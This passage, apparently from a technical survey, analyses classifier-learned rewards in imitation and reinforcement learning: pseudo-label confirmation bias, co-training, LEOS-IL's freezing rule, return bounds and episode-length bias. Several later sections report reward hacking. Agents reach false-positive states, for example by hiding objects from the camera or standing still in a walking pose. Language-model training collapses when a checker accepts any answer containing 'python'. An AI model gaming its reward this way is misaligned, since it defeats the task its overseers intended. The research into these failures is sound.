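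Arazo and colleagues used such soft pseudo-labels for photographs, but still found substantial bias. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, plain self-training misclassified 11.4% of the validation images. Mixup reduced this to 7.2%. It blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportions, so the network rarely trains towards a target of exactly 0 or 1. But with only 500 labelled images, the error with mixup was 32.1%. A batch of 100 images then contained about one human label, and the pseudo-labels dominated the loss. Arazo and colleagues therefore also guaranteed a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch.

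In ordinary self-training, the pseudo-labels are usually worst at the start, so *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) recommends adding better ones as early as possible. In imitation, good pseudo-labels can instead get worse late in training, because the classifier's task gets harder as the agent improves, whereas the photographs in image self-training stay the same as the network improves.

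### Two classifiers that label for each other

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) brought self-training into adversarial imitation in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*. They assume that most demonstrations come from an expert and the rest from someone worse, with no labels to distinguish them. Ordinary adversarial imitation would copy the mixture. They want the classifier to identify the bad demonstrations and use them as extra negative examples, but they warn that a classifier trained on its own labels can become overconfident in its mistakes.

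Their answer is co-training. They split the demonstrations into two halves and train a classifier on each:

1. Each classifier treats its own half of the demonstrations as positives.
2. The other classifier scores 640 pairs from the other half, and up to 128 of the lowest-scored pairs on the non-expert side of its boundary become negatives.
3. The agent's behaviour supplies the remaining negatives. The pseudo-labelled pairs and the agent's pairs have equal weight.

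A mistake by one classifier therefore enters the other's training data and not its own. It is reinforced only if the second classifier learns it and repeats it when labeling data for the first. That is less likely if the two make different mistakes, but both train on the same agent data and on similar demonstrations, so they will share some mistakes.

Tangkaratt and colleagues also use a symmetric loss, in which the penalties for label 1 and label 0 add up to the same constant at every score. If a behaviour is equally common among the positives and negatives, its total penalty is then constant, so it doesn't affect what the classifier learns.

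They tested the method on four simulated robots, with five runs per setting and up to 7,500 non-expert pairs mixed into 10,000 expert ones. It outperformed the other methods at the three highest noise levels. Replacing co-training with plain self-labelling lowered the final reward. When all the data came from experts, ordinary adversarial imitation tended to do better, perhaps because the pseudo-labels add their own bias.

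Their proof also shows when the agent's progress turns the ranking upside down. Let $\alpha$ be the share of expert behaviour in the demonstrations, $\kappa$ its share in the agent's behaviour, and $w$ the weight of the pseudo-labelled data among the negatives. If those pseudo-labels are correct, expert behaviour makes up $\alpha$ of the positives and $\kappa(1-w)$ of the negatives. The best classifier ranks expert behaviour higher as long as

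$$\alpha - \kappa(1-w) > 0.$$

Without pseudo-labels, $w = 0$, and the ranking flips as soon as $\kappa$, the fraction of the time the agent behaves like the expert, exceeds $\alpha$, the fraction of demonstrations that are expert. If 60% of the demonstrations are expert and the agent behaves like the expert 70% of the time, the classifier scores the worse behaviour higher. With $w = 0.5$, the ranking stays correct all the way up to a perfect agent, provided that more than half of the demonstrations are expert. If only 10% are expert, the ranking flips when the agent behaves like the expert 20% of the time.

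### Six demonstrators of unknown skill

Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL (Latent Expertise and Optimality Scoring based Imitation Learning), drops the assumption that most demonstrations are good. In the main tests, six simulated demonstrators each supply 5,000 state-action pairs, drawn partly from a fully trained policy and partly from an early, much worse version. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, these two policies earn rewards of about 6,766 and 1,266. In the varied-skill test, the share of optimal pairs ranges from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, and 15,000 of the 30,000 pairs are optimal. In the low-skill test, the share ranges from 5% to 15%, and 3,000 pairs are optimal.

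The method first trains its classifier without any practice by the agent. It guesses each demonstrator's skill $\alpha_i$ at random and then alternates between two updates. In one, the classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. If $f$ is the score of a pair, the predicted probability of demonstrator $i$ is proportional to

$$\alpha_i f + (1-\alpha_i)(1-f).$$

The rule takes this form when each demonstrator provides the same amount of data and the method uses its default settings. The other update sets each $\alpha_i$ to the fraction of that demonstrator's pairs that the classifier scores above one half. The classifier next learns from these skill estimates, which come from its own scores, so this stage is itself a form of self-training.

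The formula helps explain why narrow differences in skill are hard to use. In the varied-skill test, an optimal pair is nine times as likely to come from the best demonstrator as from the worst, and a suboptimal pair is nine times as likely to come from the worst as from the best. In the low-skill test, these ratios fall to 3 and 1.12, so the origin of a suboptimal pair is almost no guide to its quality.

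Some random starts lead to an overconfident classifier that assigns all six demonstrators nearly the same skill. Pan and colleagues therefore discard any run in which the variance of the six skill estimates is below 0.0005, and start again. One start was enough in the varied-skill test, while the low-skill test needed between 2.8 and 9.8 starts on average, depending on the task.

The variance check can reject a collapsed classifier but not one whose estimates are too high for every demonstrator. In the low-skill Ant test, the estimates ranged from 0.148 to 0.246, while the true values ranged from 0.05 to 0.15. The estimates passed because their variance was close to that of the true values. Of the nearly 5,900 pairs that the classifier labelled optimal, about 2,900 were false positives, compared with only about 16 of 15,000 in the varied-skill test.

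### Selecting, practising and freezing

The second stage lasts for 200 rounds. In each round:

1. The agent acts with its current policy.
2. The classifier trains on three tasks. It predicts the demonstrator of each demonstration pair, learns to score the agent's pairs 0, and learns from mixup blends of the agent's pairs with demonstration pairs currently selected as optimal. A blend with 70% of a selected pair has a target of 0.7.
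3. The classifier scores all the demonstrations again, and the pairs with the highest scores become the new selected set. Its size is fixed at 15,000 pairs in the varied-skill test and 3,000 in the low-skill test, which matches the true number of optimal pairs.
4. The policy trains on the softplus reward computed from the classifier's score.

The selected set is a second source of wrong labels, in addition to the agent's good behaviour, which is still labelled negative. If a suboptimal demonstration gets into the set, the mixup term raises its score, which makes it more likely to be selected again.

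Pan and colleagues count the pairs that enter or leave the set in each round, and stop reselecting after five consecutive rounds with fewer than 30 changes each. The set's size is fixed, so each pair that enters replaces one that leaves, and the rule allows at most 14 replacements in each of those rounds. That is about 0.5% of the set in the low-skill test and 0.1% in the varied-skill test. The set's membership then stays fixed, but the classifier keeps training in every later round, with new agent data as negatives, and the reward keeps changing.

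A simplified calculation suggests why freezing could matter. It leaves out the demonstrator-prediction task and assumes that the classifier only separates the selected set from the agent, and that 90% of the selected set is optimal. When half of the agent's behaviour is optimal, the ideal scores are 0.64 for optimal behaviour and 0.17 for suboptimal behaviour. When 95% of the agent's behaviour is optimal, the scores are 0.49 and 0.67. Suboptimal behaviour now scores higher because it is rarer in the agent's behaviour than in the selected set.

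This reversal limits itself if the set is frozen. The reward pushes the agent back towards suboptimal behaviour until its optimal share falls below 90%, and the ranking becomes correct again. But if the classifier reselects while the ranking is reversed, it ranks suboptimal demonstrations highest. The next set is then less than 90% optimal, so the agent would have to get even worse before the ranking recovered. In the low-skill test, there are 27,000 suboptimal pairs, enough to fill all 3,000 places in the set.

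In the actual method, the demonstrator-prediction task makes such a reversal less likely, because its labels are always correct and do not depend on the agent. The human-labelled images in the batches of Arazo and colleagues play a similar role. The calculation also fits the varied-skill test less well than the other test. There, 99.9% of the pairs first labelled optimal really were optimal, so the agent could reverse the ranking only if more than 99.9% of its own pairs were optimal. Its reward never came that close to the optimal policy's. Any damage in this test must depend on something the calculation leaves out, such as overfitting to the particular pairs in the data.

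### Removing the freezing rule

Pan and colleagues tested both parts of the procedure by removing them one at a time. The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation over five random seeds. Each seed's reward is averaged over its last five checkpoints.

| Version | Varied skill | Low skill |
|---|---|---|
| Reselect, then freeze | 6,084.6 ± 146.9 | 5,932.0 ± 335.2 |
| Never reselect | 5,593.0 ± 564.2 | 3,316.2 ± 1,207.8 |
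| Reselect without ever freezing | 2,129.8 ± 2,205.8 | 1,018.2 ± 250.0 |

Without the freezing rule, the reward fell by 65% in the varied-skill test and by 83% in the low-skill test. In the low-skill test, the agents did about as badly as the policy that supplied the poor demonstrations, and the spread across seeds was small compared with the drop. In the varied-skill test, the spread was larger than the mean, so results must have differed greatly between seeds, and one or two seeds may have avoided the collapse entirely. Even so, the drop in that test was about four times its standard error.

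The middle row shows that reselection is valuable when the first labels are poor. When the set never changed, about half of it was wrong throughout training, and the low-skill agents lost 44% of their reward. They still earned three times as much as the agents whose classifier never stopped reselecting. In the varied-skill test, where the initial set was almost perfect, reselection brought a small gain at best, and reselection that never stopped was ruinous.

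All of these figures come from Ant. Pan and colleagues also ran the complete method on three other simulated robots, but they removed the freezing rule only on Ant. The effect there is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but five seeds on one robot cannot show how common the collapse is on other tasks.

### Selecting too many demonstrations

If wrong labels in the selected set cause the collapse, deliberately adding more should lower the reward further. An experiment on the size of the set tests this. When the set is larger than the number of optimal pairs, some of its pairs must be wrong, however good the classifier is. With 3,000 optimal pairs among 30,000, selecting 20% gives a set of 6,000, at least half of which are wrong.

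| Test | Share selected | Least possible share of wrong pairs | Reward on Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 5% | 0% | 5,887.6 ± 263.8 |
| Low skill | 10% | 0% | 5,932.0 ± 335.2 |
| Low skill | 15% | 33% | 3,663.4 ± 1,950.9 |
| Low skill | 20% | 50% | 1,756.6 ± 902.6 |
| Varied skill | 10% | 0% | 5,403.8 ± 378.7 |
| Varied skill | 30% | 0% | 5,809.0 ± 274.8 |
| Varied skill | 50% | 0% | 6,084.6 ± 146.9 |
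| Varied skill | 55% | 9% | 4,109.2 ± 2,204.9 |
| Varied skill | 60% | 17% | 3,641.0 ± 1,237.7 |
| Varied skill | 70% | 29% | 2,383.0 ± 1,059.7 |

In both tests, the reward fell with every increase in the unavoidable errors. Leaving out good pairs lowered it far less. In the low-skill test, half of the optimal pairs gave almost the full reward, and in the varied-skill test, a fifth of them gave 89% of it. Pan and colleagues conclude that false positives are the greater danger and that a smaller set is safer.

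The reward depends on more than the share of wrong pairs. Wrong pairs lowered it by a third in the varied-skill test, where at least 9% of pairs were unavoidably wrong, and by about as much in the low-skill test, where the minimum was 33%. The true shares may have been higher.

An oversized set may also keep the freezing rule from taking effect, because the cutoff then falls among suboptimal pairs, many of which probably have nearly equal scores. A small change in the classifier could swap dozens of them in or out, so the set might never have five rounds with little change. Some of the lost reward could therefore come from continual reselection rather than from the set's size. The low-skill results are consistent with this explanation. Selecting 20%, with at least half of the set wrong, gave a reward of 1,757, while the fixed set that was also about half wrong gave 3,316. But both figures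 vary widely across seeds.

The experiment is good evidence that wrong pairs in the selected set harm the agent. It does not show whether a nearly optimal agent causes the classifier to choose wrong pairs, because the size of the set made errors unavoidable from the first round.

The best size also depends on a number that Pan and colleagues set to the true share of optimal pairs, which a user would not know. Someone without the true labels might instead use the average of the method's own skill estimates, which was 0.197 on Ant in the low-skill test. They would then select almost 20% of the data, which was the worst setting in that test.

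### Confused and overconfident

Pan and colleagues describe the classifier as increasingly "confused" by a nearly optimal agent, but also say accumulating errors reinforce its "overconfidence". These descriptions can apply to successive steps of the same process, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

When the agent is nearly optimal, the warranted scores are close together, so small chance variations in the data decide the ranking. The selection rule ignores how close the scores are and always chooses the same number of pairs, even if the lowest-scoring pair it selects has a score of 0.501 and the highest-scoring pair it leaves out has a score of 0.499. The mixup term then uses the 0.501 pair as a full positive, even though its ranking was uncertain, and further training raises its score to a confident value.

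No measurement confirms the last step. Pan and colleagues counted the wrong labels of the complete method before and after reselection, but they reported only the reward for the version without freezing. They also did not report how far the scores were from one half or how well the scores matched the true labels. They inferred the overconfidence from the collapse in reward. They knew the true label of every demonstration pair, so counting the errors in each round without freezing could show directly whether wrong labels accumulate.

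In another variant of the method, Pan and colleagues replaced the demonstrator-prediction task during practice with ordinary training on the pseudo-labels, so the classifier learned about the demonstrations only from its own labels. This version did only slightly worse, on Ant and one other robot in the varied-skill test, which suggests that self-labelling alone does not make training collapse. Pan and colleagues tentatively attributed the small drop to overconfidence.

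The other variant took the selected set from the true labels. It still counted the agent's good behaviour as negative throughout, but its rewards were about the same as the complete method's, and slightly better on two robots in the low-skill test. So false negatives from the agent do little harm here as long as the positives are right. When the selected set isn't frozen, the damage therefore probably comes from changes to that set.

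Every version used mixup, including those that collapsed. Mixup softens the targets, as it did for the photographs, but it can't help much if the classifier keeps selecting the wrong examples to blend.

Pan and colleagues also compared LEOS-IL with the co-training method. On Ant, co-training earned 102 with demonstrations of varied skill and 2 with demonstrations of low skill, far less than ordinary adversarial imitation. They attribute this to both its assumption about the demonstrations and the remaining overconfidence. The assumption alone could explain the low-skill result. With 10% optimal demonstrations, the ranking should flip once the agent is 20% optimal, even if the pseudo-labels are perfect. With 50%, the condition holds for any imperfect agent, but the margin shrinks to zero as the agent improves. The comparison therefore gives little information about how well co-training limits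 overconfidence when its assumption is true.

### Whether a stable set is a correct one

The freezing rule measures how much the set changes, so a classifier that kept repeating the same mistakes would satisfy it just as well as one that had found all the optimal pairs. Confirmation bias makes such repeated mistakes a real possibility, since a network whose errors are hard to correct will also produce a stable set.

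The complete method's error counts in the low-skill test, averaged over five seeds, show how much the quality of the set can vary.

| Robot | Labelled optimal before practice | Wrong among these | Wrong among the 3,000 after reselection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,896 | 2,899 | 53 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,102 | 1,102 | 3 |
| Swimmer | 3,844 | 844 | 363 |
| Walker2d | 7,012 | 4,047 | 228 |

The reselected set was almost entirely correct on Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. About 8% of it was wrong on Walker2d, a walking robot, and 12% was wrong on average on Swimmer. The spread across seeds on Swimmer was nearly as large as the average, so some runs did much worse than others.

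The drop from 2,899 errors to 53 reflects both a better classifier and knowledge of how many pairs to keep. Before practice, the method labels every pair scoring above one half as optimal, which on Ant gave almost twice as many pairs as it should have. If the truly optimal pairs already have the highest scores, cutting the list to 3,000 removes most of the false positives.

Reselection can also add errors. On Swimmer with varied skill, the first classifier labelled all 15,000 optimal pairs correctly and averaged fewer than one false positive. After reselection there were about nine. That is still very few, but reselection can do little to improve labels that are already nearly perfect, and it may make them worse.

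So freezing works best if the set becomes correct before the agent becomes good enough to mislead the classifier. In the low-skill test on Ant, the errors fell early enough for this. But a classifier that settled on wrong pairs in the first few rounds would pass the same test, and the rule would then prevent its mistakes from being corrected.

### What the recovery theorem requires

Pan and colleagues also prove a theorem about the surrogate reward. It assumes that the classifier's score is exactly the probability that a pair is optimal, that this probability is below 1, and that the agent never leaves the pairs covered by the demonstrations. Write $\rho_*$ for the optimal policy's occupancy measure and $\rho_\pi$ for the agent's, both scaled to add up to one, and let $r$ be the surrogate reward. If every policy available to the agent satisfies

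$$\sum \frac{\rho_\pi^2\, r}{\rho_*} \;\le\; \sum \rho_*\, r,$$

where the sums run over the pairs that the optimal policy visits, then the policy with the highest surrogate return has exactly the optimal policy's occupancy measure.

The condition is meant to exclude agents that collect more reward by repeating a few highly scored actions. Pan and colleagues say openly that without it the surrogate reward may favour such agents. But the condition is much more demanding than it looks. Suppose the reward is the same for everything the optimal policy does. It then cancels from both sides, and the condition becomes $\sum \rho_\pi^2/\rho_* \le 1$. Now take another policy that stays within the same pairs but visits them in different proportions, so that $\rho_\pi = \rho_* + d$, where the differences $d$ add up to zero. Expanding the square gives

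$$\sum \frac{(\rho_*+d)^2}{\rho_*} = 1 + 2\sum d + \sum \frac{d^2}{\rho_*} = 1 + \sum\frac{d^2}{\rho_*} > 1.$$

Every such policy violates the condition. For example, if the optimal policy grips the block from the left and from the right equally often, an agent that grips from the left 60% of the time and from the right 40% of the time gives a sum of 1.04. The theorem's conclusion also fails here, because both policies earn the same surrogate return, so that return doesn't favour the original proportions.

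The condition still fails if the rewards are unequal. Suppose gripping from the left earns 4.6, gripping from the right earns 6.9, and the optimal policy does each half the time. It averages 5.75, so an agent that always grips from the right earns more. In general, if the agent can shift a little probability in either direction between two things the optimal policy does, at least one of the shifts breaks the condition.

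The theorem is therefore mainly useful when the optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. Any other policy must then eventually take an action that the optimal policy never takes, and an exact classifier gives those actions no reward. One would still have to check the condition, because a policy could stray briefly and still spend more time than the optimal policy on certain well-rewarded state-action pairs.

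The theorem also assumes that the surrogate reward $-\ln(1-f)$ is finite, which conflicts with the first stage of the method. To estimate the demonstrators' skill, Pan and colleagues assume that the data contains some pairs that are almost certainly optimal. An exact classifier would score these pairs 1, making their reward infinite. A real network's scores stay just below 1, so the rewards are finite, but their size depends on how far training has pushed the scores toward 1.

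The theorem also assumes that the classifier has finished training. While the agent practises, the LEOS-IL classifier is also trained to score the agent's behaviour 0, so even with unlimited data its scores would move away from the true probability of optimality as the agent improved.

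## How classifier errors damage the policy

Pan and colleagues prove their theorem for an exact classifier, but real classifiers make mistakes, and the agent learns from mistaken rewards as if they were correct. A short calculation gives an upper bound on how much return the agent can lose as a result.

### The return bound

Let $r$ be the task reward that nobody wrote down and $\hat r$ the surrogate reward, on the same scale. Suppose they differ by at most $\delta$ for every state and action. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under $r$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return under $\hat r$. Later errors count for less because of discounting, so

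$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots \;=\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest surrogate return and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest true return. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first and last steps apply the bound above. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher surrogate return than $\hat\pi$. Training on the wrong reward therefore lowers the true return by at most twice the largest shift in return.

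With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. An error of 0.05 per step can shift a policy's measured return by 5 and lower the agent's true return by as much as 10. This worst case occurs if a firm grip is worth 0.60 per step, a clumsy grip is worth 0.50, and the classifier's reward is 0.55 for both. The agent then has no reason to prefer the firm grip and may end up with a return of 50 instead of 60.

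The bound applies to errors in the reward, which can be much larger than errors in the classifier's score. With the softplus reward, increasing the score from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the reward by 0.11, while increasing it from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the reward by 0.69. If a classifier gives a score of 0.95 to behaviour that should get 0.53, the reward is too high by 2.24 at each step.

### Why a low average error is not enough

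To use the bound, one needs the largest error in any state the agent might reach. Testing a classifier gives only its average error on data that someone has already collected. The exact shift in a policy's return is

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\big(\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big),$$

with the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ scaled to add up to one. So the average that matters is the one over the agent's own behaviour, and training changes that behaviour in whatever direction raises the surrogate reward.

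Suppose one state in a thousand in the training data is a false positive, with a surrogate reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the classifier is right everywhere else. Its average error is 0.001. An agent that finds this state and stays there collects a surrogate return close to 100 and a true return close to 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on the outputs it overrates.

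*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, reward and acceptability are strongly correlated (about 0.88). But the third output has the highest reward, so a model that maximises the reward produces only that output, and the average acceptability of its outputs falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

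A weak agent may never find an output that the classifier wrongly scores highly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), more capable agents tended to earn less true reward, even though the true and surrogate rewards were strongly correlated in most tasks. In some tasks, the true reward dropped suddenly once the policy network passed a certain size. A classifier that has worked well with one agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

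### False positives that the agent learns to reach

Xu and Denil studied how agents behave when trained on a fixed reward model. They recorded a policy at different stages of its training, from random movement to mastery, and labelled the camera images with the true reward. They trained a network to predict the reward from an image, then froze it and trained a new agent on its predictions.

Exploits appeared in all three tasks. The simulated walker stood still in a walking pose. In the lifting task, the arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high even after the arm had dropped the object. In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a similar case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera.

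The training data already contained many failures from the policy's early stages, but examples of ordinary failure apparently don't teach a network to reject a trick that no earlier policy used. Taking the lowest prediction from several networks also helped only at first. The agent on the walking task soon got worse because none of the networks was reliable in the states it had reached.

Xu and Denil then added a classifier to detect whether a state resembled the labelled data, and they set the reward to zero for states that did not. They trained one version of the classifier with the agent's states as negatives and another with positive-unlabelled learning. On the lifting task, the original model's reward predictions had been too high. The version trained with negatives made them too low, and the agents performed about as badly as before. With positive-unlabelled learning, the agent did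 about as well as one trained on the true reward.

Singh and colleagues instead had a person label a few of the highest-scored states, about one for every 250 to 500 steps of practice on the real arm. With these labels but no automatic negatives from the agent's own states, the success rates were 60% for pushing the mug, 100% for draping the cloth and 0% for shelving the book. Only the combination of labels and automatic negatives reached 100% on all three tasks.

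In the combined method, the agent's states are already negatives, so the person's answer changes the training data only when it is "yes", which adds a success to the positives. On the mug task, where training with automatic negatives alone never succeeded, the improvement therefore probably came from new examples of success and not from exposing exploits.

### When nothing earns a reward

Automatic negatives can leave the agent with almost no reward anywhere. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze where the agent starts in the top left corner and all the examples of success lie in the bottom right. A boundary almost anywhere between the corners separates the negatives from the successes perfectly, and further training pushes the scores on the agent's side towards zero.

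If a step towards the goal raises the classifier's score from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the softplus reward rises by only 0.0001, while the log-odds reward rises by 0.69, which is large enough to learn from. But where the classifier had no training data, the direction in which its log-odds rise depends on how the network extrapolates, and following it may lead the policy into a wall.

Li and colleagues found that common restrictions such as weight decay and early stopping could make the reward misleading instead of flat. With an ordinary classifier, their agent got stuck at a place that was close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall.

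Their alternative gives unfamiliar states a score near one half. To score a state, it considers both possible labels:

1. Add the state to the training data as a success, retrain the classifier, and record the probability $p_1$ that it now gives to success in that state.
2. Add the state as a failure instead, retrain, and record the probability $p_0$ that it now gives to failure.
3. Use $p_1/(p_1+p_0)$ as the score and as the reward.

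If the state is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label easily, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the score is close to one half. If the data contain many similar states labelled as failures, one extra success hardly changes the classifier, so $p_1$ and the score stay low.

The calculation is exact for a classifier that treats every state separately. Suppose a state occurs $N$ times in the agent's data and $G$ times among the examples of success. Then $p_1 = (G+1)/(N+G+1)$ and $p_0 = (N+1)/(N+G+1)$, so the score is

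$$\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

For a state that is not among the examples, the score is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98. The agent therefore earns a reward for reaching a new state, and the reward shrinks each time it returns. A neural network also generalises between similar states, which can keep scores higher in the direction of the goal.

Retraining a network twice for every state would take far too long, so Li and colleagues use meta-learning to find starting weights from which one gradient step gives nearly the same result as full retraining.

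MURAL was tested in simulation on two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a four-legged robot and a robot hand, with five training runs each. It learned faster than the same kind of agent with an ordinary classifier, and its final performance was often better. The agent with the ordinary classifier still did worse when it was given a bonus for reaching new states. In a maze, the MURAL agent had visited only about 70% of the states by the end of training, so it was not just exploring everywhere. However, the classifier received positions and similar quantities rather than camera images. With images, a change in lighting could make a familiar state look new and earn an undeserved reward.

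Here, unfamiliar states deliberately get a score of one half, which is often a false positive. This does little lasting harm because visiting such a state lowers its score. Xu and Denil's models were fixed, so nothing corrected their false positives, and the arm could keep hiding the objects throughout training.

### Rewards that prolong or end an episode

An equal error in the reward at every step is harmless if all episodes last equally long, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. If the agent can end an episode or keep it from ending, the same error can change which policy is best. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that adversarial methods usually treat the reward after an episode ends as zero. A positive reward at every step then encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and a negative one encourages it to end the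 episode.

The table shows the return, with $\gamma = 0.99$, from a 10-step and a 100-step episode when every step has the same score.

| Reward | Score at every step | Return from 10 steps | Return from 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.5 | 6.6 | 43.9 |
| $\ln D$ | 0.5 | −6.6 | −43.9 |
| Log-odds | 0.1 | −21.0 | −139.3 |
| Log-odds | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 0.9 | 21.0 | 139.3 |

The softplus reward is never negative, so it favours longer episodes whatever the score. This helps if the task is to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with a constant score of 0.5, which requires no demonstrations. It reached about a third of the expert's reward and did better than behavioural cloning. Good results on a balancing task are therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

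On tasks that the agent should finish quickly, the same bias causes failure. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which an expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A looping agent returns from the second state to the first once before finishing. The ideal classifier for telling the two apart gives scores of 0.5 to the first move, 0 to the move back and 0.67 to the finishing move, so the softplus rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. The expert's return is 1.78 and the looping agent's is 2.44. An agent that circled forever would have a return of 34.8. Retraining the classifier on that agent would raise the reward for finishing, but if the reward for the first move stayed at 0.69, the finishing move's score would have to be within about $10^{-15}$ of 1 for finishing to give a higher return than circling.

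The log-odds reward can have either sign, so its bias depends on the classifier's confidence. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent, so the agent's rewards are mostly negative, which encourages it to end episodes early. An overconfident classifier could create the same incentive late in training. If a nearly perfect agent gets scores of 0.1 when the correct score is 0.5, its reward is −2.2 per step instead of 0.

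*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this by having the classifier score the end of an episode too. When an episode ends, the expert or agent enters an artificial absorbing state and stays there forever. An extra input marks this state, and the classifier learns to score it like any other. If the agent falls over sooner than the expert, the absorbing state is more common in the agent's data than in the expert's, so its score drops and falling earns less reward. Once the agent matches the expert, every step earns 0.69 before and after the end, so the length of the episode no longer affects the return.

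On simulated arm tasks with 600 human demonstrations, the softplus reward failed completely without absorbing states, while the full method learned quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a practical drawback, that adding absorbing states turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra software around the environment.

### Value estimates fitted to old rewards

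Most of these agents also train a value network, which estimates the return from each state and action. The policy learns to prefer actions with high estimates. When the classifier changes, these estimates still reflect the earlier classifier's rewards.

A typical update replaces each value estimate with the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the old estimate for the next step. Suppose the arm has learned to pinch the block by one corner, which earned 1.20 per step, while a firm grip earns 0.69. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their values are 120 and 69. When the classifier's error is corrected, the reward for pinching falls to 0.30, so its value should be 30. The first update gives $0.30 + 0.99 \times 120 = 119.1$. The remaining error shrinks by only 1% with each pass over the data, so pinching keeps the higher estimate for 83 passes. Algorithms that add up rewards over several steps at a time correct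 the estimate faster, but the policy can still keep using an exploit after the classifier error that caused it is corrected.

Reusing stored experience makes the problem worse if the rewards are stored with it. Kostrikov and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Xu and Denil all recompute the reward with the latest classifier whenever they reuse an old step. This keeps outdated rewards out of the training data, but the value network still starts each update from its old estimates. Training the classifier more slowly gives the value network more time to adjust, but also leaves each exploit in place for longer.

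*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial imitation as typically unstable because the reward keeps changing. The paper offers this as background and does not test it. Wrong labels and overfitting can also make training unstable, so it is unclear how much of the instability comes from outdated values.

### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

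Many researchers consider false positives worse than false negatives. A single false positive can ruin a policy, because the agent searches for high rewards and can return to the misclassified state repeatedly. A false negative does less harm as long as some other success still earns a reward.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested how incorrect rewards affect a simulated arm learning to reach a point in space. In some runs they changed a share of the negative rewards to positive ones, and in others they did the reverse. The arm still learned when they gave negative rewards for a very large share of its successes, but its performance fell sharply as they gave positive rewards for more of its failures.

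However, when few steps reach the goal, the same error rate produces many more false positives than false negatives. If one step in a hundred reaches the goal, turning 10% of the negative rewards positive corrupts 99 steps in every thousand, while turning 10% of the positive rewards negative corrupts one. This imbalance may explain some of the difference.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, ran a similar comparison in games with very rare rewards. They created either false negatives, by removing the reward from a percentage of the states that deserved one, or false positives, by adding a small reward of 0.1 to the same percentage of the whole map. The false positives did more damage, but there were probably many more of them. Huang and colleagues also prove that false positives raise an upper limit on the agent's loss while false negatives do not, though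 a higher limit need not mean a higher loss. They acknowledge that such sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

The results with real reward models are more persuasive. These models compared the agent's behaviour with written instructions, and in the game Montezuma's Revenge they rewarded the agent even for falling off cliffs. On a navigation task called Minigrid, one of them lowered the agent's score from 24.9 to 12.4. Giving a single reward, and only above a strict threshold, raised the score to 31.2. The stricter rule misses more successes, but on this task the reduction in false positives evidently helped more than the extra misses hurt. On Montezuma's Revenge, the same change made almost no difference.

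A fairer comparison of false positives and false negatives holds constant how well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones. If a checker rewards each answer with 1 or 0, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checker errors in language-model training, including one that held this difference at 0.3. Models trained on code scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. False positives were still worse, but the gap between the two scores was much smaller than the drop from the error-free score in either case.

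Those errors were random, so the model could not learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can trigger may stop its progress or make performance collapse. In one experiment they cover, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, likewise found that training on code tolerated moderate random errors, but they warn that their comparison of the two error types does not show which is worse in general.

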